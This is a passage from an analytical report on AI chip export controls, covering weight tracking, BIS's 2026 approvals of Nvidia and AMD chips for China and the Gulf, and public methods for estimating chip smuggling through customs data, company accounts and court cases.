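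The hardest gap to close concerns model weights. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so checking a registry for missing items would not reveal the copy, and weights have no equivalent of a chip's identifier. A file can have a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing a single weight produces a different code. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside one closely monitored data centre. This can't recover weights that have already leaked or that a developer has released openly.

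A chip registry could still help indirectly, since anyone with a copy of the weights needs chips to run the model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and inspectors would have trouble finding so few, as the example with 40 missing chips shows.

### Would China or the Gulf states join?

The main attraction for the Gulf states would be access to American chips. Under Belfield's plan, countries would have to track their chips and meet safety standards before they could import large quantities of the best ones. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits. But a country that could account for its chips would have a strong answer to claims that it was passing them to China. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, is already developing a system to show how customers use its computing power, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

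The incentive to register depends on what the United States offers in return. G42 already has licence-free access to advanced chips, so it has less to gain from accepting tighter checks. Washington could make registration a condition of keeping that access. Gulf governments might accept this more readily if their neighbours had to meet the same condition and couldn't read their entries.

China has less reason to join a registry that the United States controls. Belfield thinks an allied system without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access to chips by proving that it followed the rules. That offer was weak by late 2026, when Congress was preparing to ban sales of better chips and China had a growing supply from Huawei. The registry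 would also have to include Huawei's chips to show China's total.

China might gain more from a registry that imposed the same duties on both countries. It would have to disclose its own chips, but it could check how many chips American companies had and whether the United States was keeping to any joint limit on AI. The United States could check the same things in China, including chips it had never licensed. Neither country would have to trust the other's published totals, but American companies would have to accept inspections of data centres in places such as Virginia.

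## What totals hide: chip approvals for China and the Gulf

A registry that several governments can read is still only a proposal, and most governments publish totals at best. If a total is enough to judge a government's decisions, there is little reason to publish more. Anyone can now test this by using the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of 19 November 2026 to compare the total number of AI chips that BIS approved for China with the individual entries that make it up.

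### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China" and that the United States would receive 25% of the revenue. BIS then began deciding these applications case by case. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

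The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip just below the limits and sell it to China under the policy.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. A distributor in Singapore that wants to resell H200s to a company in Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States, pay a 25% tariff and have them tested before it can send them to China. ArentFox Schiff suggests the tariff may be a way for the government to collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees.

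An applicant must give BIS the following certifications and information:

- how many units of the product it has shipped for use in the United States
- that US customers will get their existing orders without delay, and that production for China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users
- that its exports to China and Macau will stay within 50% of its US shipments
- that the chips won't go to prohibited buyers or to restricted military, military-intelligence or weapons uses
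- how the recipient checks its own customers and physically protects the chips
- the names of intended remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places
- if the recipient rents out computing power, that it won't pass model weights trained on the chips to users BIS doesn't know about
- that a US laboratory with no financial stake in the recipient will test every shipment

The public can read these requirements but can't see how any applicant met them. Lawyers also describe the 50% limit differently. ArentFox Schiff's summary compares the total computing power of AI products going to China with that of AI products shipped to US customers. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) describes a limit on the quantity of each product.

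If the limit applies to each product, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to US customers before it could export all the chips that BIS approved. If the limit covers all AI products together, Nvidia could probably meet it easily, because its newer chips add so much computing power to its US shipments. Without figures for those shipments, nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether Nvidia meets the limit under either reading.

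### From one total to 21 approvals

If BIS had published only totals, readers would have learned that companies asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26%, by 11 May 2026. That rate looks fairly strict. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and didn't seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

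The individual entries make BIS look less consistent than the totals do. BIS approved 21 applications, covering 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. Alibaba got only about 8% of what it asked for, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything. Alibaba's request made up more than a quarter of all the chips companies asked to sell, and without it the approval rate rises from 26% to 32%.

The remaining 2.56 million chips also can't be counted as refusals, because BIS may have refused some applications, reduced others and still been considering the rest on 11 May. The total doesn't include later approvals either. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

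The main buyers in the released records were as follows:

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved | Share of total | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% | Yes, since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17% | Not among the four listed buyers |
| Didi | 99,780 | 11% | Not among the four listed buyers |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | Added in June 2026, after approval |
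| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | Added in June 2026, after approval |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% | Added in June 2026, after approval |
| All others | 358,088 | 41% | Not among the four listed buyers |

Three groups of companies account for 45% of the approved chips. Readers need this figure to judge whether the sales would strengthen a few large AI developers or many smaller businesses, but they cannot get it from the total.

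Some buyers are hard to recognise by name. Mathur reported that AMD's approval to supply Tencent named a subsidiary, Orient Power Holdings Limited, and that its approval to supply ByteDance named Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. A reader who searched only for "Tencent" or "ByteDance" could have missed half of the chips approved for each group. Entries are much more useful when they include the parent company.

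At least six approvals were for 75,000 chips each. Nvidia could sell that many to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell that many to units of each of ByteDance, Tencent and Didi. This looks like a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer from each seller, and Nvidia's spokesperson said the approvals came with "limited volumes". The lawyers' summaries of the January rule don't mention such a limit, so BIS may have followed an unpublished policy. If this was the policy, Tencent and ByteDance could double their allowance by buying from both sellers.

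A count of chips also understates AMD's share of the approved computing power. Business Today reports that the committee's document didn't specify which model each buyer applied for, but the committee said the approvals covered H200s and MI325Xs. If all of AMD's chips were MI325Xs and all of Nvidia's were H200s, AMD had 34% of the approved chips but 40% of their computing power.

### When the Pentagon listed the buyers

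The claim that drew the most attention was that 272,000 chips, 31% of the total, were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) referred to approvals for designated "Chinese Military Companies like Alibaba and Tencent". Both were on the list by November, but only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales.

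At the time of approval, companies on the Pentagon's list accounted for 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 but soon withdrew that listing.

The lower figure fairly reflects what BIS knew when it made its decisions, although the withdrawn February listing should have alerted officials to the Pentagon's concerns. The higher figure matters more for deciding whether to allow the remaining chips to be shipped. BIS could reconsider an approval if the buyer's status changed before delivery.

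Officials could have included a line for listed companies in a published total, but they would have had to choose which date's list to use. They would have reported 272,000 chips with the June list and 150,000 with the list at the time of approval. Readers of the entries can work out both figures.

### Installers and the "low" risk of diversion

Nvidia's applications also named companies that would help deliver or install the chips. Installers would not appear in a list of customers. Rep. Brian Mast, the committee's chair, described two of these companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as suspected smuggling fronts. "Both are fake companies," he said, adding that he would be very concerned if BIS had approved sales to them. Neither company replied to questions from CNBC.

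New York Times reporters had found both companies' listed offices empty that month. According to RedState, a conservative news site that reviewed the records, the Times also traced two of New Matrix's owners to a company that Commerce had put on its blacklist in 2024. The Times found that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer on the same list. RedState identified three other installers in the records that had appeared in the Times investigation, including one linked to a state-owned supplier of the Chinese army.

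This is good reason to question the applications, but it doesn't prove smuggling. BIS's 2025 guidance treats an empty office as a warning sign, but an office can be empty for innocent reasons. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, so the records can't show that an installer diverted any of them.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later confirmed that Chinese buyers had asked the company to use Maginfra and New Matrix, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). When lawmakers asked him about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the January rule because BIS approves a sale to a particular recipient and requires assurances that restricted military users won't get the chips. Those assurances offer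 little protection if an installer can take the chips elsewhere in China.

Every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low". The exporters made this assessment, not BIS. Because the rating was always the same, it didn't help officials decide which applications needed a closer look. If BIS had published totals by risk level, they would have looked reassuring, with 100% of applications rated low-risk. Readers have reason to doubt the rating only when they can see which companies were to handle the chips.

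A buyer's name can lead readers to corporate ties that they would have no reason to look for if they saw only the number of chips and the destination. On 6 April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company in Hong Kong. RedState, drawing on the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, traced its ownership to Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, which also owns 80% of a manufacturer of components for Chinese radar and missile systems. Nvidia says that it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and won't do so.

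The table sets out how much readers learn about the China approvals from each source:

| Subject | From the total alone | From the entries | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 879,868 chips approved out of 3,444,160 | 21 approvals, by seller and buyer | Full list of approvals after 11 May |
| Strictness | 26% approved | 8% for Alibaba, 100% for Tencent | Why BIS treated them differently |
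| Military links | Nothing | 150,000 chips for a company then on the Pentagon's list, 122,000 for three added later | Which units of these companies would use the chips |
| Intermediaries | Nothing | Names of installers | What checks BIS made on them |
| Risk of diversion | Nothing | "Low" in every application | The evidence for this rating |
| Delivery | Nothing | "Approved, not shipped" on 11 May | How many chips arrived later, and where they are |

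### How BIS wrote the conditions

The entries couldn't show how officials had settled the terms of the sales. According to the committee's account of his interview, Teter said Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for the H200 around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and the companies suggested changes. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented the companies' position on a call with officials from several departments.

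Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) adds that in January Teter told more than a dozen officials working on the terms that he had met Trump and that Trump "wants this to go fast". If so, some of the officials responsible for the safeguards were also under pressure to finish quickly.

The committee's Republican majority summarised this as Chinese military companies helping to write US security conditions, which goes further than the evidence it published. Governments often ask companies whether they can comply with a proposed requirement, and the summary doesn't identify any company proposal that BIS accepted. Judging the buyers' influence would require comparing the draft conditions with the final ones.

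### How many chips arrived

The label "Approved, not shipped" was correct on 11 May, but the records were six months old when the committee published them. Kessler told the committee in July that very few H200s had shipped. He also referred to a confidential list that Commerce had provided, so some lawmakers may have known more than he said in public.

Reuters reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). For Tencent, this was about 7% of the 150,000 chips BIS had approved.

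By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. In July, The Information, a technology publication, had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

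The word "shipped" is ambiguous in these reports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under the US licence a chip has arrived once it reaches a warehouse there, but Beijing still controls whether it can enter the mainland. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't supply enough power to run them. An official figure for shipments would have to specify whether the chips had reached Hong Kong or the mainland.

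The figure of 600,000 is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. BIS had approved only 579,868 chips from Nvidia by 11 May, so the stockpile alone would exceed Nvidia's approved total, without counting the chips that had reached the mainland. Nvidia has also said that it shipped only a fraction of the H200s it had permission to sell. The extra chips might have come under later approvals or by another route, or the sources might have been wrong.

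Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed sales to China in the three months to October also suggests that it sold far fewer chips than were approved. According to CNA, an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $900,000 in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,500 a chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for 64,000 chips, or about 11% of Nvidia's approved total. At $25,000 a chip, it would pay for 96,000, or about 17%.

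Sales in the previous quarter might add a few tens of thousands of chips, but not enough to reach 600,000. The chips in Hong Kong may still have belonged to Nvidia or been awaiting payment, in which case they wouldn't yet appear in its revenue.

Even the revenue figure is less precise than many reports suggest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed products in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia didn't report H200 revenue separately. Nvidia may therefore have sold fewer H200s that quarter than the estimates above suggest.

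Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had halted these shipments, but didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The entries the committee published two days later therefore described permissions Nvidia had already stopped using.

Licence records also leave out sales that need no licence, which made up most of what Chinese customers bought from Nvidia. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, according to Inquisitr. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, so these customers accounted for about $11 billion, more than four times the licensed Hopper sales. Reuters had reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards that comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. These orders cover more than three times as many chips as the approved licences, though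 each card is less powerful.

### Reactions to the release

Commentators often treated approved chips as if they had been delivered. In Inquisitr's paraphrase, Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that military-linked companies had received more than 30% of the chips sent to China. Outlook India warned that an approval isn't a shipment, but the same article repeated the claim that these chips "went to" the listed companies. Freedom Bunker described the 879,868 approvals as what the government had "let through".

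The mistake changes the scale of the problem. The records support the claim that listed companies had permission to buy 272,000 chips, but the delivery reports support a figure of about 10,000 for Tencent and perhaps similar amounts for one or two others. McGuire's more important question was whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. The answer doesn't depend on deliveries, because approving a sale can be a bad decision even if Beijing stops the chips at the border.

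The totals that the committee released in 2021 for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC also didn't separate sensitive goods from ordinary ones, which made them misleading. Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*, a Reuters report, states that 80 of the 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because Huawei was on the blacklist. The same was true of 121 of the 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers. These details made the government's decisions look better, so officials don't always gain from publishing only totals.

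BIS replied to the 2026 release that Congress had received information on refusals as well as approvals, and that decisions involved "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". Commerce also cited the security requirements in the January rule. None of this explains why Tencent got all the chips it asked for and Alibaba got so few. BIS could have defended its record better by describing what the other departments had advised or how it had checked the installers.

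Nvidia and AMD both said they had followed the law, and Nvidia added that licensing had taken more than half a year. Neither company said how many chips it had shipped. The public knows least about AMD's 300,000 chips, because the press reports on deliveries are about Nvidia's H200.

Democrats and Republicans on the committee both criticised BIS. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, said that it "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Rasgon, however, called Nvidia's H200 sales to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. They made up at most about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so he is right that they matter little to its business. But their share of sales doesn't measure the chips' military value, which depends on who uses them.

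Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's fell 7.7% on the day of the release. These falls are weak evidence that the release hurt either company, because the technology-heavy Nasdaq index also fell 2.2% and investors were waiting for congressional hearings on Nvidia.

### The Gulf approvals

The US government has been quicker to announce some figures for the Gulf. On 19 November 2025, exactly a year before the committee's release, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised chip exports to two companies. It named them, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, and gave a ceiling equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The public learned similar facts about China only after press leaks and a committee vote.

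The wording of the ceiling could mean 35,000 chips for each company or 35,000 for the two together. The $1 billion estimate from the Office of Rep. Meeks works out to about $28,600 a chip if the companies share the ceiling, or $14,300 if each has its own. The first price is more plausible, but the estimate comes from critics of the sale and doesn't establish what Commerce meant.

A count of chips also understates the Gulf approvals relative to those for China. 35,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 118,000 H200s, if each GB300 counts as one of Nvidia's B300 processors. If the two companies shared the ceiling, the Gulf approvals were about 4% of the later approvals for China by number of chips and about 12% by computing power. If each company had its own ceiling, both percentages double.

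The announced ceiling was also much lower than the figures in earlier plans. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. That month Nvidia announced that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. Neither plan was a licence, and they covered different periods and buyers. Adding them together would count some chips more than once.

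Commerce said that its November approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the requirements. The public couldn't tell how G42 and Humain would have to keep Chinese users away from the chips, or how BIS would respond if they failed. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the sales partly because of the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's close relations with China. Assessing that objection requires knowing the conditions of the sales as well as the published ceiling.

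For China, BIS published general requirements for applicants in the January rule but not the buyers or quantities. It named the buyers for the Gulf and published a ceiling, but did not publish the requirements. Outsiders cannot use either set of disclosures to check whether a particular buyer met the terms of its approval.

Microsoft has disclosed more about its chips in the Emirates than the US government has. In November 2025 the company said that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. It said it had received further licences in September 2025 for GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft also named the types of chip and described some of their uses, including access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

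Microsoft's figure is easy to misread because it is given in A100 equivalents. An A100 scores about 5,000 on BIS's measure of computing power and a B300 about 54,000. If Microsoft used a similar measure, the equivalent of 60,400 A100s would be only about 5,600 B300s. Microsoft therefore probably had permission for much less computing power than G42 and Humain, even though 60,400 is larger than Commerce's figure of 35,000.

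Microsoft also chose what to disclose. It was describing its investment in the Emirates to a possibly sceptical public, and had good reason to stress that it had licences and would use the chips responsibly. A company with a less favourable story could say nothing. Such disclosures can fill gaps in official figures, but a legislature can't depend on them.

Official figures for the United Arab Emirates may become less informative now that G42 can receive advanced chips without a licence, because the total of approved licences could fall while shipments rise.

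### Which questions each kind of disclosure can answer

A legislator's questions about these sales can require very different records:

| Question | A total | Individual entries | What else the legislator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the government approving more chips than last year? | Yes, if the coverage stays the same | Yes | Computing power as well as numbers |
| Does it favour some buyers? | No | Yes | Reasons for each decision |
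| Are sales to China within 50% of US shipments? | No | No | Figures for US shipments |
| Are military-linked companies getting approvals? | Only with a separate line for them | Yes | Date of each listing and approval |
| Who will handle the chips? | No | Yes, if they name installers | Checks on those companies |
| Did the chips arrive? | Only if it counts shipments | Only if BIS updates them | Export and import records |
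| Are buyers keeping to the conditions? | No | No | The conditions and results of inspections |
| Who influenced the conditions? | No | No | Drafts, correspondence and testimony |

BIS could answer more of these questions without naming any company if it published better totals. For example, it could have reported in May that it had approved 150,000 chips for companies on the Pentagon's list and that none had left the country. That would have given people enough information to debate whether to sell to such companies, and would have prevented much of the confusion about deliveries. BIS could also publish the approval rate with and without its largest applicant.

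But officials would choose the categories, and they can only choose ones they have thought of. BIS probably wouldn't have published a line for installers with empty offices. If nobody at BIS had noticed the problem, a confidential report to Congress based on BIS's own analysis would have left it out too, and only someone outside the agency who had the names could have found it.

Releasing the names left the question about deliveries unanswered. Two weeks later, lawmakers were still asking Nvidia about its H200 shipments in private interviews, and Meeks expected more questions in the new year, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

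## How far official figures can be checked from outside

Lawmakers can question Nvidia in private about its H200 deliveries, but researchers and journalists can't make the company answer, and US export declarations are confidential. To check official figures, they rely on other countries' trade statistics, company accounts, court documents and interviews. They have found signs of large diversions, but the best public estimate gives a range whose top is more than five times its bottom, and most of the evidence comes too late to stop a shipment.

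### Customs statistics

Most countries publish the value of their trade by product and partner, so outsiders can compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, as they do with arms reports. Researchers call this mirror comparison, and a large gap can be a sign of smuggling.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers costing $30,000 per chip, it would represent just over 100,000 chips. This method can work even when the seller lies to customs, because selling these chips is legal in China and the importer has less reason to hide them.

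Epoch describes the sixfold gap as consistent with smuggling but does not call it proof. Resale through other countries might explain a good part of the gap, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore who resells them to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but those costs are far too small to explain the gap.

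There is also no separate international customs code for AI chips. Most of these chips cross borders inside servers, and the main heading for servers, 8471, also covers laptops. Processors shipped on their own fall under code 854231. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, puts world imports under that code at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's entire revenue in the year to January 2024 was $60.9 billion, so most of that trade must have been other companies' chips or chips that crossed more than one border.

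Statistics for a single route can still reveal a sudden change. Taiwan, where companies build many of the world's AI servers, exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed the jump within weeks. But the figures couldn't show whether Malaysia was building data centres, buyers were stocking up because the US diffusion framework was due to apply from May, or someone was sending the servers on to China.

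Epoch has also combined customs records from many countries with domestic production figures. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

### Where Nvidia records its sales

Nvidia used to report revenue by billing location, the place where a customer receives its invoice. On that basis, Singapore was its second-largest market in the year to January 2025, with $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total. This made people suspect that chips were reaching China through Singapore.

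In February 2025 Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. In its annual report for that year, Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% and said that customers used the country to centralise their invoices. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't conflict. On the minister's figure, at least $22 billion of products billed to Singapore went elsewhere, but he didn't publish a breakdown by destination.

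Later in 2025 Nvidia began to divide its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and recalculated its figures for earlier years. The table compares the old and new figures for the year to January 2025. The old figures come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, and the new ones come from the copy of Nvidia's accounts in EdgarTools' *Segment Information*.

| Region | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
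|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | No separate figure |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Total | $130.5 billion | $130.5 billion |

The new method raised China's figure by $7.9 billion, or 46%, without any change in where the chips were. Chinese companies had evidently received invoices for these purchases outside China. They did not necessarily break the rules, because Nvidia also sells products that need no licence, and the customers may have used the chips abroad.

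US export rules often depend on where a buyer's parent company is based, so the location of a buyer's headquarters is more relevant to them than where the buyer is invoiced. But Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location it reports. For example, when a server builder in Taiwan buys chips for an American cloud company, the sale can count as Taiwanese.

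Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026 show $19.7 billion in revenue for China, about 9% of the total, and no separate figure for Singapore. Repeating the minister's check would therefore require the old type of figure, which Nvidia no longer publishes.

Third-party copies of company accounts can introduce errors. In Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography*, the row for January 2025 lists $19.9 billion for the United States, which covers three months, and $23.7 billion for Singapore, which covers a full year. A reader who misses the difference could wrongly conclude that Singapore was the larger market.

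### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

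Epoch reached this figure from two directions. It first listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and then divided by the share of smuggling that it thought investigators and journalists had detected:

total smuggled = credible known diversions ÷ share detected

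Estimates of the share of diverted chips that are detected are largely guesswork. Epoch's median estimate is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. If known diversions came to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 125,000, and a rate of 10% would imply a million.

For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese resale market by the number of chips each sold. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of diversions.

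Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results, which made the final range narrower than either of the original ranges. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Epoch acknowledges that some of the same chips are probably counted in both, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

Two other estimates give lower medians. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated that smugglers took a median of about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the results as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets:

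| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges overlap a lot, but this only weakly confirms them. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for the resale market. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

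Researchers who count only documented cases get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found 50 diverted shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the problem. The shipments are worth less than half a per cent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese trade figures, so the larger estimates depend almost entirely on inference.

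Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips also contain errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted the chips owned by Oracle, an American cloud company, from other owners' totals. This had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). The error was small relative to the world total, but it was larger than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China.

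Estimates of chip ownership also aren't an independent check on companies. They draw on chip sellers' statements, analysts' research and press reports, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. If Nvidia misstated its sales, the estimates could include the same error. For China, Epoch AI concluded that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in use.

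### Megaspeed and the courts

Two cases account for about 89% of the alleged diversions on Epoch's list. One is the US prosecution of three men connected to Super Micro, over servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors explicitly claimed that $510 million worth reached China, though they appear to believe the real figure was much higher. The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 may include chips that were in storage, in transit or missing from the catalogue, so Epoch allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

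The public had no warning of this from official totals. Sales to companies in Singapore and Malaysia generally needed no US licence at the time, so Megaspeed's purchases would not have appeared in licence figures. US and Singaporean officials visited the company in June 2025, which presumably counts as one of the 1,840 end-use checks in BIS's annual report for that fiscal year. But readers can't tell from the total that one check concerned a customer with billions of dollars of AI chips.

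Press reports on Megaspeed appeared more than a year before the US government published its own timeline. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarised a New York Times investigation of the company in October 2025, and the Commerce and Justice departments published their timeline on 16 November 2026. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June.

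The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complained that the department still had to explain why this had taken so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the department has not announced charges against it.

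The strongest evidence that restricted chips moved came from serial numbers. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, after its reporters matched serial numbers in Chinese financing documents. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then traced the numbers to a system it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

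The data centre has links to Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed. But *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the system. Gigabyte wouldn't name the Malaysian customer or confirm whether it had sold to Megaspeed. The serial numbers therefore link the start and end of the route but don't identify the companies in between.

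Courts have dealt with far fewer chips. In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department announced in December that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to Epoch, the plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. No licence total could have included these chips, because the exporter had no licence. They make up about 0.6% of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions.

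### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan disclose

Singapore publishes the most about cases involving AI chips when it prosecutes someone. In November 2026, prosecutors there charged a Chinese businessman in a case involving 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The court hasn't decided the case. The charges give the number of servers and purchases more precisely than trade statistics could, but they came at least 20 months after the last purchase.

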